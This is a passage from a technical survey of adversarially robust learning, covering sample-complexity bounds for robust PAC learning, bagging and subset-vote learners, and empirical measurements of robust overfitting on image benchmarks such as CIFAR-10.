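The Gaussian lower bound applies to algorithms that must work for most values of $\theta$. A real data set corresponds to a single distribution, and an algorithm suited to it may need far fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues mention that image classifiers could need fewer examples than the bound if real images are less noisy than data from the Gaussian model, or if the algorithm contains prior knowledge about the right $\theta$. Convolutional layers already supply some of this knowledge because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image.

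The robust gap of 53 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is consistent with the Gaussian model, but overly small networks or the training procedure could also contribute. A large gap therefore does not show that the model describes real data. Experiments that change only the amount of data can help separate these causes. The Gaussian lower bound also applies to any larger family that contains all the Gaussian problems, because a sample size that suffices for every member of the family must suffice for the Gaussian ones.

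Evasion need not multiply the number of examples at all. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study learners who know only that the probability of each label changes smoothly with the input. In one case they cover, this probability changes at a limited rate, and the share of inputs for which it lies within $t$ of 1/2 is at most proportional to $t$. The best guarantee for the robust risk then exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk by an amount of order

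$$n^{-2/(d+2)}+\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the same as without an evader. The second does not shrink with more data, and in the worst case no classifier avoids it, even if the learner knows the distribution. Ordinary learning is already slow here, since halving the first term with ten coordinates takes 64 times as many examples. Thus, robust learning in the Gaussian model needs many times more examples than ordinary learning partly because the ordinary task needs only one.

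How closely a detector resembles the Gaussian model depends on how the evidence is spread across features and what the evader can change. A spam filter that adds up slight evidence from thousands of words, most of which the sender can replace, resembles the hard case. A malware detector that relies on a few features the program needs to run is closer to Dan and colleagues' problem with one strong coordinate. There is little direct evidence on either kind of detector because most theoretical work on data and robustness uses simple synthetic distributions and most experiments use images, as Xiong and colleagues found.

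## Sample sizes that suffice for every distribution

A detector's owner rarely knows whether the data resemble the Gaussian model, so a guarantee that covers every distribution would be more useful. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning studies such guarantees. As in the first section, the learner must come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest robust risk in $H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The class $H$ is robustly PAC learnable if, for all positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single finite sample size is enough for every distribution. The realizable case covers only distributions for which some classifier in $H$ has a robust risk of zero. The agnostic case covers all distributions, so even the best classifier in $H$ may make errors.

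Let $v$ be the VC dimension of $H$. In ordinary learning with finite $v$, a learner who minimizes training errors needs nearly the smallest possible sample. RERM works just as reliably against an evader if the robust loss class has finite VC dimension. For each classifier in $H$, this class contains the function that maps every example to the classifier's robust loss on it, which is 0 or 1. But the VC dimension of this class can be infinite even when $v$ is 1.

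### Detectors that each miss different disguises

The construction that Montasser and colleagues used to prove this in 2019 is easy to follow for two examples. Take two pieces of malware, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with no disguise in common. Let $a$ and $a'$ be disguises of $x_1$, and $b$ and $b'$ disguises of $x_2$. Four detectors flag every input except the disguises listed here:

| Detector | Inputs it misses | Robust loss on $x_1$ | Robust loss on $x_2$ |
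|---|---|---|---|
| $h_{00}$ | none | 0 | 0 |
| $h_{10}$ | $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $h_{01}$ | $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_{11}$ | $a'$ and $b'$ | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses form all four patterns, so the robust loss class has VC dimension at least 2. The detectors have VC dimension 1. To label two inputs in all four ways, they would need one detector that misses both inputs and another that misses only one. The only two inputs that any detector misses together are $a'$ and $b'$, and no detector misses just one of these.

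The same idea works for $k$ pieces of malware and $2^k$ detectors, as long as no two detectors miss the same disguise. The detectors still have VC dimension 1, while the robust loss class has VC dimension at least $k$. Each piece of malware needs $2^{k-1}$ different disguises, so the construction depends on large perturbation sets.

To defeat every proper learner, Montasser and colleagues take $3m$ pieces of malware and keep only the detectors that the evader can beat on exactly $m$ of them. The data distribution is uniform over $2m$ of the files, so the detector that is vulnerable only on the other $m$ has zero robust risk. A proper learner with $m$ examples must pick one of these detectors. It can choose one whose vulnerable files are all outside the sample, but it does not know which unseen files the distribution includes. If the sample contains $m$ different files, the distribution includes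 half of the $2m$ unseen ones. On average, then, the distribution includes at least $m/2$ of the chosen detector's vulnerable files, so the detector's expected robust risk is at least 1/4.

RERM solves the sample game here with a value of zero and still does no better than this. Montasser and colleagues prove that, for every proper learner, some distribution of this kind makes the robust risk exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combine the constructions for all $m$ into one class of VC dimension 1. No sample size is enough for a proper learner to learn this class robustly, although enough data would reveal all the files in any one of the distributions.

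When the files come from a single construction, an improper learner can achieve zero robust risk by taking the majority vote of any three different detectors from that construction. Each disguise gets past at most one of the three, so the majority flags every file. The majority vote is not a member of the class, because every member is vulnerable on $m$ files.

Such extreme failures need not occur in practice. For linear classifiers and the usual limits on perturbation size, the VC dimension of the robust loss class is at most a constant times $v$, so RERM works. RERM also works if each input has at most $k$ permitted alterations. In the realizable case, it then needs a sample of order $v\log k/\varepsilon$, up to further logarithmic factors. But $k can be enormous. If an evader can change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 steps out of 255, there are up to $17^{3072}$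 versions of the image, and $\ln k$ is about 8,700. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practical class of neural networks has the same problem as their constructed class.

### A vote that a few examples determine

Montasser and colleagues also prove that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension, for any perturbation sets. In the realizable case, their learner first runs RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, of order $v$, which produces a finite list of classifiers. It then adds all permitted alterations of the training inputs to the data. There may be infinitely many, but the learner needs to keep only one from each group whose members all get the same label from each listed classifier.

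The next step is boosting, which combines weak classifiers into an accurate majority vote. For any weighting of the altered inputs, some classifier on the list has a weighted error below 1/3. The algorithm finds it by drawing a small sample according to the weights and running RERM on the training examples that the drawn inputs came from. The resulting classifier is correct on all permitted alterations of those examples, including the drawn inputs, so by ordinary learning theory it can be correct on most of the other altered inputs. Boosting repeatedly increases the weight of the inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and the final vote is correct on every permitted alteration of every training example.

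This is a zero-sum game within the sample game. One player picks an altered input, and the other picks a classifier from the list. Boosting approximates a good mixed strategy for the second player, and the majority vote replaces that mixture with a single deterministic classifier.

A zero loss on the sample does not guarantee a low loss on fresh data, so the proof also uses the fact that a few training examples determine the vote. If $k$ examples are enough to reconstruct the classifier, there are at most $m^k$ possible classifiers. The union bound then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

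$$R(\hat h)\le\frac{k\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

For 50,000 examples, $k=100$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 2.2%.

In this method, $k$ is of order $v\,v^*$, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension. It swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, so $v^*$ is the largest number of classifiers whose predictions can form every possible combination as the input varies. It is always less than $2^{v+1}$, and some classes reach $2^{v+1}-1$, so the required sample may grow exponentially with $v$. With $v=10$, $v^*$ can be 2,047, and $v\,v^*=20{,}470$ is too large for a useful bound from 50,000 examples. Computing the vote is also impractical, since it takes on the order of $m^v$ runs of RERM.

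### The best learner for given perturbation sets

A finite VC dimension $v$ is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose $H$ contains every classifier and the evader can turn any input into any other. Then $v$ is infinite, but a classifier can be robust only if it gives all inputs the same label. If some classifier has zero robust risk, one training example is enough to learn which label to use.

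Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, found a learner that takes the perturbation sets fully into account. They represent the learning problem as a graph whose vertices are the data sets of $n$ examples that some classifier in $H$ labels correctly under attack. An edge connects two data sets if they share $n-1$ examples and their remaining examples have opposite labels but a common perturbation $z$. A learner who has seen the shared examples and then receives $z$ cannot tell which data set is the true one. Whichever label it chooses for $z$ is right for only one of the two, so the choice amounts to directing the edge towards that data set.

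A learner is therefore a way of directing every edge. On a given data set, its leave-one-out error is at most the fraction of examples that have an edge pointing away. The best learner makes the largest such fraction as small as possible. With $2n-1$ examples, its worst-case expected robust risk in the realizable case is at most four times that of any learner with $n$ examples.

The graph also yields a replacement for the VC dimension, namely the largest $n$ for which, in some finite part of the graph, every choice of directions leaves a data set with at least $n/3$ such examples. A class is robustly learnable exactly when this number is finite, and the required sample size is proportional to it, up to logarithmic factors. The number is hard to compute, and the learner is impractical because the graph includes every possible data set. As of 2022, the claim that this number never exceeds a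 constant times $v$ was still a conjecture.

The same paper shows that a learner can fail if it knows only the perturbation sets of its training inputs, as in adversarial training. In the example, inputs come in groups of three: one clearly harmful, one clearly benign and one doubtful. In each group, the evader can turn either the harmful or the benign input into the doubtful one, but not both. A learner that knows which of the two the evader can change can label the doubtful input without any data. A learner that knows only the perturbation sets in the sample has to guess in every group it has not seen. With $3m$ groups and $m$ examples, that is at least two thirds of them. Half the guesses are wrong on average, and each wrong guess leaves one of the two clear inputs open to attack, so the expected robust risk is at least $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac16$.

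The class in this example has infinite VC dimension. If $v$ is finite, a learner does not need to know the other perturbation sets. Two 2026 papers showed that without this knowledge it still needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

### No single perturbation beats most of the classifiers

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced boosting with a much simpler method. Bagging is an old technique that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Montasser's learner repeatedly picks a number $t$ between $m/4$ and $m-1$, draws $t$ examples with replacement from the first $t$ training examples, and runs RERM on them. In the realizable case, the vote has a robust risk of order

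$$\frac{v+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The required sample is thus linear in $v$, where the 2019 bound could be exponential. This also settles the 2022 conjecture.

Let $\hat h_S$ be the classifier that RERM returns for a sample $S$ of size $m$. The proof depends on the difference between two quantities:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\mathbf 1[\hat h_S(z)\ne y]\Big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in U(x)}\Pr_S\big(\hat h_S(z)\ne y\big)\Big].$$

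The quantity on the left is the expected robust risk of a single RERM classifier, where the evader sees the classifier before choosing a perturbation. For some classes, at every sample size there is a distribution on which this risk exceeds a fixed constant. In the quantity on the right, the evader has to choose one perturbation of $x$ to use against all the classifiers that RERM might have returned. This quantity is at most of order $v/m$, up to a logarithmic factor. The evader may be able to make each of these classifiers err, but on most examples it needs different perturbations for different classifiers.

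The argument for this starts with a rule that assigns one perturbation to every input and is fixed before the sample is drawn. Against this rule, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem in which the altered inputs replace the originals. RERM classifies all the altered training inputs correctly because it allows for every perturbation, so its expected error on fresh altered inputs is the usual one for a class of VC dimension $v$. Because the rule may depend on the data distribution and the learner's method, it can pick, for every input, the perturbation that the largest share of possible RERM classifiers misclassify, which gives the quantity on the right. The argument does not apply to an evader who attacks a single classifier, because that evader's rule depends on the sample.

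A majority vote is wrong on $z$ only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong on it, so its robust risk is at most twice the quantity on the right. This bound holds even if the evader knows the vote and attacks it directly, so the learner doesn't need to keep anything secret.

The learner has only one sample, so it has to create the others by resampling. If it draws $m-1$ examples with replacement from $m$, each example is missing from the resample with probability at least $1/e$, or about 37%. For any given example, enough of the classifiers were therefore trained without it that their votes on it show how the method does on fresh data.

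### Counting the failures

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026), published in September, independently obtains the same rate in the realizable case. Its learner runs RERM on subsets of the training sample instead of resamples. Each subset includes each example with probability 1/2, and the exact version takes a vote over the predictors trained on all $2^m$ subsets. The proof is mostly a counting argument.

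Suppose some classifier in $H$ labels all $m$ examples in a sample correctly under attack. For each example $x_i$, form the vote from all subsets of the other examples and let the evader attack $x_i$. Let $q$ be the number of times the evader succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that $q\le60v$, however large $m$ is. For each success, choose one perturbation $z_i$ of $x_i$ on which the vote was wrong and call it the witness.

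Now consider all $2^m$ subsets of the full sample. For each success, at least half of the subsets without example $i$ give a classifier that is wrong on $z_i$. These are at least a quarter of all subsets, so the average classifier is wrong on at least $q/4$ of the $q$ witnesses. It follows that at least one subset in 16 gives a classifier that is wrong on at least $q/5$ witnesses. If fewer did, the average would be below

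$$\tfrac1{16}\,q+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac q5=\tfrac q4.$$

Sauer's lemma, a standard result on the VC dimension, limits the number of error patterns that classifiers in $H$ can produce on $q$ inputs. For $q\ge v$ there are at most $(eq/v)^v$. Some single pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least a fraction

$$\frac1{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

of all subsets.

But a subset that contains example $i$ cannot give a classifier that is wrong on $z_i$, because RERM classifies all perturbations of its training examples correctly. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore leave out all the examples on whose witnesses the pattern has errors. There are at least $q/5$ of these, and only a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets, or less, leaves them all out. Comparing the two fractions gives

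$$2^{q/5}\le16\left(\frac{eq}v\right)^v.$$

The left side grows much faster with $q$ than the right. For $v=1$ and $q=60$, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, so $q$ must be smaller than 60. For larger $v$, the same comparison gives $q\le60v$.

A fresh example comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so any of the $m$ examples is equally likely to be the fresh one. The expected robust risk after training on $m-1$ examples is therefore at most $60v/m$. For $v=10$, 60,000 examples are enough for an expected robust risk of 1%, whatever the distribution and the perturbation sets. To get a bound that holds with high probability rather than only on average, the learner forms a vote from the first $t$ examples for each $t$ between $m/4$ and $m-1$, then takes the majority of these votes.

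The size of the perturbation sets does not matter because the proof fixes the witnesses independently of the individual classifiers, so Sauer's lemma applies to $H$ itself. If the evader could choose a different perturbation against each classifier, the proof would have to count patterns of robust losses, and the class with VC dimension 1 can produce every possible pattern.

### When no classifier is perfect

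In the agnostic case, RERM may misclassify its own training examples, so training it on a subset that contains example $i$ can produce a classifier that is wrong on $z_i$. Hanneke and Shaeiri then compare the errors on the examples a subset keeps with the errors on those it leaves out. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more errors under attack than the best classifier for the whole sample. On the witnesses, how well $H$ can fit random signs limits the difference in errors between the two groups.

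The learner also replaces the simple majority vote with a score and a cutoff. An input's score is the share of classifiers that label it harmful, averaged over votes from different initial parts of the sample. The learner chooses the cutoff on a held-out third of the data. For a harmful example, only the lowest score in its perturbation set matters, and for a benign example only the highest. Choosing the cutoff is therefore a threshold problem, much like the suspicion-score example in the first section, so the cutoff is easy to learn.

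Let $R^*$ be the lowest robust risk in $H$, and let $B=(v+\ln(1/\delta))/m$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner achieves

$$R(\hat h)\le R^*+C\big(\sqrt{R^*B}+B\big)$$

for some constant $C$ that does not depend on the problem. In the worst case, this requires a sample of order $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. Much less is enough when $R^*$ is small. With $B=0.0001$ and $R^*=0.01$, for instance, the shortfall is 0.0011 times the constant, compared with about 0.01 times the constant when $R^*$ is close to 1. Montasser's agnostic bound is larger by logarithmic factors and does not shrink with $R^*$.

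No learner can improve on Hanneke and Shaeiri's rates by more than a constant factor on every perturbation set, because when the evader cannot change anything, robust learning is ordinary learning, for which matching lower bounds are known. A learner may still need far fewer examples for particular perturbation sets.

The guarantee is too weak for large neural networks. With 50,000 examples, $60v/m$ is below 1 only if $v$ is at most 833, but a network that can fit every possible labelling of those examples has a VC dimension of at least 50,000. Adversarial training also finds RERM solutions only approximately. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore leave open the question of whether bagging adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting. Meunier and colleagues' small experiment with mixtures of networks is weak evidence that it would.

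### How many times to run RERM

Computing an exact vote over $2^m$ subsets is infeasible, so Montasser's learner uses a random selection of classifiers, running RERM on the order of $v^*+\ln(1/\delta)$ times. With that many classifiers, each label's share of the vote is close to its share in the exact vote on every input at once, so the evader cannot exploit the selection. The runs are independent, so the learner can do them in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

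In ordinary learning, a majority vote of three independently trained classifiers can achieve the optimal rate. Montasser proves that a robust learner with access to the class only through RERM can need at least $v^*$ runs. For every $v$ and every sample size, there are classes with $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any such learner with fewer than $v^*$ runs has a robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. When $v=10$, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs to avoid this, regardless of sample size.

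The smallest case has $v=1$ and $v^*=3$. Suppose RERM has returned two detectors, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Montasser's construction contains two inputs that $f_1$ labels benign and $f_2$ labels harmful. One is a disguised harmful example and the other a disguised benign one. Any rule that combines the answers of $f_1$ and $f_2$ gives both inputs the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. Remembering the training data doesn't help, because the two inputs come from a part of the input space that the sample almost certainly doesn't cover, and the construction randomizes which one is harmful.

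A third detector would label the two inputs differently, and a majority of the three would be right on both. For larger $v$, the construction divides the returned detectors into two groups and contains a suitable pair of inputs as long as each group has at most $2^v-1$ members. With $2^{v+1}-1$ detectors, at least one group must exceed that limit.

This lower bound applies to specially constructed classes. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ equals $v$, and for networks with threshold activations, $v^*$ is at most polynomial in $v$. Even then, each run of RERM for a neural network corresponds to a complete adversarial training run, so the theory would require far more runs than is practical.

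### Why robustness costs more on Gaussian data

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. But Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning in the Gaussian model does need more examples, by a factor that grows with the number of features. Their lower bound applies to every algorithm, including bagging.

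Both results hold because one concerns an easy distribution and the other concerns the hardest ones. Linear classifiers through the origin with $d$ features have VC dimension $d$, so a sample size that works for every distribution must be at least proportional to $d$, even without an evader. The Gaussian model is much easier than the hardest distributions, since one example can be enough for ordinary learning and robust learning needs only on the order of $\sqrt d$. The evader increases the number of examples needed in the Gaussian model, but it does not raise the number needed for the hardest distributions by more than a constant factor.

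Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that results for particular distributions can differ from those that hold for every distribution. Even without an evader, minimizing training error is not always the best method for a known family of distributions. An owner who knows that the data are nearly Gaussian therefore has reason to use that knowledge, but cannot expect robustness without extra data.

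The comparison keeps the class $H$ fixed, but robustness may require a much richer class, as in Li and colleagues' construction, and the sample requirement then grows with the VC dimension of that class. The 2026 results guarantee near-optimality within $H$, where the best robust risk may still be high.

### Tolerance and a learner who moves second

Theorists have also made robust learning easier by changing the rules. In tolerant learning, the evader can move an input by up to $r$, but the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best classifier in $H$ against a stronger evader, who can move it by up to $(1+\gamma)r$. Before 2026, this made much better guarantees possible. For inputs with $p$ coordinates, Montasser gives the best earlier sample size as roughly

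$$\frac{v\,\big(\ln v+p\ln(1+1/\gamma)\big)+\ln(1/\delta)}\varepsilon.$$

For CIFAR-10 images and a tolerance of 10%, $p\ln(1+1/\gamma)$ is about 7,400. Bagging removes this factor and needs no tolerance at all.

Tolerance also weakens the guarantee. Suppose half of all files are malware with a suspicion score of 4.05, and the rest are benign with a score of 3. If the evader can lower the score of malware by up to 1, a threshold of 3.02 makes no errors. With a tolerance of 10%, the learner only has to compete with the best threshold against an evader who can lower scores by up to 1.1. That evader can move malware to 2.95, below the benign files, so the best threshold has a robust risk of 1/2. A tolerant learner could therefore satisfy its guarantee with a detector that is wrong half the time.

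The remaining advantage of tolerance is that it allows simpler learners. Hanneke and Shaeiri report that a tolerant version of RERM works under certain geometric conditions, and that "almost proper" learners need a sample size roughly linear in $v$, with no further assumptions about $H$. Fully proper learning can fail even with tolerance and VC dimension 1.

Another change is to let the learner see the attacked inputs before labelling them, so that the evader moves first. In transductive robust learning, which Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro studied in 2021, the learner receives $n$ labelled training examples and $n$ unlabelled test inputs that the evader has already altered. It only has to label these test inputs with few errors and does not have to produce a classifier for later use.

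Seeing the disguised files before choosing a detector can help a great deal in the example with $3m$ pieces of malware. A proper learner who moves first has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4, averaged over the possible distributions. If the learner instead sees $m$ disguised files first, it can choose a detector that flags all of them, because each file gets past at most one detector in the class and there are more than $m$ detectors. It would have to choose again for the next batch, because an evader who knows the chosen detector can beat it. A mail provider could hold back messages and label them in batches, but a malware scanner that has to decide before a file opens can't wait for a batch.

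## Robust overfitting measured on image benchmarks

The bounds for neural networks are too loose to predict how well an adversarially trained network will perform on new images, so researchers have measured its performance experimentally. They usually train a network against projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks and track its error rates on PGD-attacked training and test images during training.

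Schmidt and colleagues published such curves for two data sets in 2018. On MNIST, the robust test error stayed close to the robust training error, and the network reached a robust accuracy of about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the curves separated, which produced the robust gap of 53 percentage points mentioned earlier. The same network still classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so its ordinary generalization gap was at most 13 points. (The paper calls the 87% a test error but means accuracy.)

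### Robustness that peaks and then declines

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, studied how the robust test error changes during training. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, and divided the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Both the simulated evader and the evader at test time used ten PGD steps. Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on all four data sets they tried:

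| Data set | Evader's limit | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 per pixel value | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | Euclidean length 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per pixel value | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
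| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 4/255 per pixel value | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length (see below) | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The final errors are averages over the last five epochs. For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training two published networks instead of starting from scratch, and the first network's robust error varied by about nine points between its last epochs. The paper gives three different limits for the Euclidean attack on ImageNet (76/255, 128/255 and 3), so that row is hard to compare with the others.

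On CIFAR-10, the robust error rose by 8.2 points while the error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so a test on unaltered images alone would not have revealed the decline in robustness.

The rise in robust test error is more informative than the robust generalization gap, because a classifier can be near-optimal despite a wide gap, as the first section showed. The networks from the best and final epochs have the same architecture, so both belong to $H$. The final network therefore has a higher population error than the best classifier in $H$, by at least the difference between the two networks' population errors. On the test set, that difference is 8.2 points. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the test errors of all 200 networks in a run are within 2.1 points of their population values for this attack, with 95% confidence. The final network is then at least 4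 points worse on fresh data than the network from the best epoch, although it is the better solution of the sample game.

When robust overfitting begins depends on the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started with a learning rate ten times lower, the robust test error began to rise before the first rate cut. When the perturbations had a Euclidean limit, it rose from the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the rate gradually on CIFAR-10. This made the curves smoother but did not prevent overfitting, and the best epoch was always worse than the best epoch with a sudden cut. Later experiments have tried to explain why the error rises.

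A larger network lowers robust test error but does not prevent robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 network, the lowest robust test error during training fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%. The wider network's error still rose 7 points from its lowest value to the end of training. More parameters and more epochs both make it easier to fit the training data, but only the extra epochs increased the robust test error.

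### Early stopping and its competitors

Some of the apparent progress in adversarial training came from early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best epoch instead of the last one. TRADES, a method from 2019, trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predictions. Its reported robust test error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, which other researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. The public code stopped one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let it run to the end, the robust error was 44.1% at the best epoch and 50.6% for the final network.

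Rice and colleagues applied early stopping to plain adversarial training, using the architecture and 20-step attack from the TRADES paper. The error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the TRADES result. They concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the improvements reported for newer algorithms.

They also compared early stopping with standard remedies for overfitting, using a smaller network on CIFAR-10:

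| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error of the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, with 1,000 training images held out | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on the squared weights | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% (the paper gives both) |
| Cutout: hide a patch of each training image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup: train on blends of two images and their labels | 46.3% | 49.1% |
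| Extra unlabelled images with guessed labels | 40.2% | 47.1% |

All rows except the first are for the network at the end of training. None of the other remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. When Rice and colleagues combined each remedy with early stopping, only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping alone. Strong penalties on the weights closed the gap between the training and test curves, but the robust test error was higher than with weaker penalties.

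Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested another possible remedy on CIFAR-10, dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training. With the strongest TRADES penalty they tried, dropout narrowed the robust generalization gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With plain adversarial training, the gap narrowed from 49.9 to 44.1 points only because the network became less accurate on its training images, and robust test accuracy fell slightly, from 43.5% to 43.1%.

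### When the simulated evader is too weak

Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. Since PGD is slow, some learners train against a single gradient step instead. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes how the accuracy of such a network under PGD can suddenly drop to 0%, even on the training images, and calls this catastrophic overfitting. The network has learned to withstand only the weak attack used in training. The learner can detect the collapse by running PGD on a small batch of training images, and then stop training.

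After a catastrophic collapse, the learner has not solved the sample game, because the simulated evader plays badly. Robust overfitting occurs even when the attack is the same in training and testing, and no check on the training images reveals it. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that the decline is also gradual rather than sudden. A learner that avoids the collapse can still overfit. Rice and colleagues trained a network against a single-step attack with a step small enough to prevent the collapse, and its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

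### Perfect solutions of the sample game

A robust training error near zero is weak evidence of low robust error on new data, because many classifiers can solve the sample game perfectly on the standard image data sets. If any two training images with different labels differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ in at least one pixel value, their perturbation sets do not overlap, so some classifier labels every image in them correctly.

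Yang and colleagues measured the distances between training images with different labels. On CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212, while $2\varepsilon$ is 0.062 for the usual $\varepsilon$ of 8/255. On MNIST, the smallest distance is 0.737, while $2\varepsilon$ is 0.2 for the $\varepsilon$ they used. SVHN contains a duplicated image with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Without these three of the 73,257 examples, the smallest distance is 0.094, still more than $2\varepsilon$. The smallest distance in a subset of ImageNet also exceeds $2\varepsilon$ when three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images are excluded.

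One perfect solution on the training set is to give every input the label of the nearest training image. If training images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, a training image that the evader moves by less than $r$ is still closer to its original than to any training image with another label, so it gets the right label. On CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual $\varepsilon$.

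This argument does not extend to new images. Every CIFAR-10 test image is at least 0.220 away from any training image with a different label, but the nearest training image with the same label may be even farther away. Zero empirical robust risk determines a classifier's labels only inside small cubes around the 50,000 training images. Classifiers that agree inside these cubes can disagree anywhere outside them, like the equilibrium thresholds in the first section.

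Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness and accuracy need not conflict on such images. This follows if the classes are also separated across the whole distribution, as Li and colleagues assumed. However, the measurements cover only samples, and as a sample grows, the distance between its closest images from different classes can shrink but not grow. The test sets contain no near-conflicts, which suggests that near-conflicts are rare but doesn't rule them out.

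When perturbation sets do overlap, it is still possible to calculate the value of the sample game. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, did this for two classes, and Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, extended the calculation to more. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a randomized classifier labels example $i$ correctly after the worst alteration. If several examples with different labels can all become the same input, their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, because the classifier has to divide its probability between their labels. The lowest possible robust loss is therefore

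$$1-\max_{q\ge0}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m q_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in e}q_i\le1\ \text{ for every such group } e.$$

If three examples belong to three different classes, and the adversary can perturb any two of them to the same input but not all three, then each $q_i$ can be 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three, so its loss is 2/3. If no perturbation sets overlap, every $q_i$ can be 1 and the value is zero.

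Dai and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the evader's change to each image. The exact calculation was too large for the full ten-class training sets, so they computed upper and lower bounds, which are nearly equal for small limits. The value is zero at limits of 1 and 2 on CIFAR-10, and at 1.52 and 2 on MNIST. These limits are about two to four times the 128/255 that Rice and colleagues used. At the same limits, the best networks with proven robustness had losses of 0.6 and 0.8 on CIFAR-10, and 0.27 and 0.44 on MNIST.

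The zero value assumes that the learner can choose any classifier, but training can produce a much higher loss. Dai and colleagues trained a network with TRADES on a sample with three CIFAR-10 classes and found a loss of about 0.6 at a limit where the optimal loss was close to zero. Stronger evaders can thus keep a network from solving even the sample game. In Schmidt and colleagues' experiment, the evader was weaker, and the network solved the sample game and had loss only on fresh images.

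### How the attack and the choice of epoch affect the figures

Each of these robust test errors was measured with a particular attack, and a better attack can only raise them. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. For 48 of 49 networks from earlier papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those.

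Under AutoAttack, the measured robust accuracy of Rice and colleagues' networks fell from 58% to 53.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1% to 19.0% on CIFAR-100. Their main finding still holds, because the CIFAR-10 network's 46.6% error under AutoAttack is below the 51.4% measured with PGD alone for the fully trained network.

PGD can be especially misleading for networks trained with fast methods. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions. Three networks trained with one of the fast methods averaged 47.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one of the three was probably far less robust than PGD suggested.

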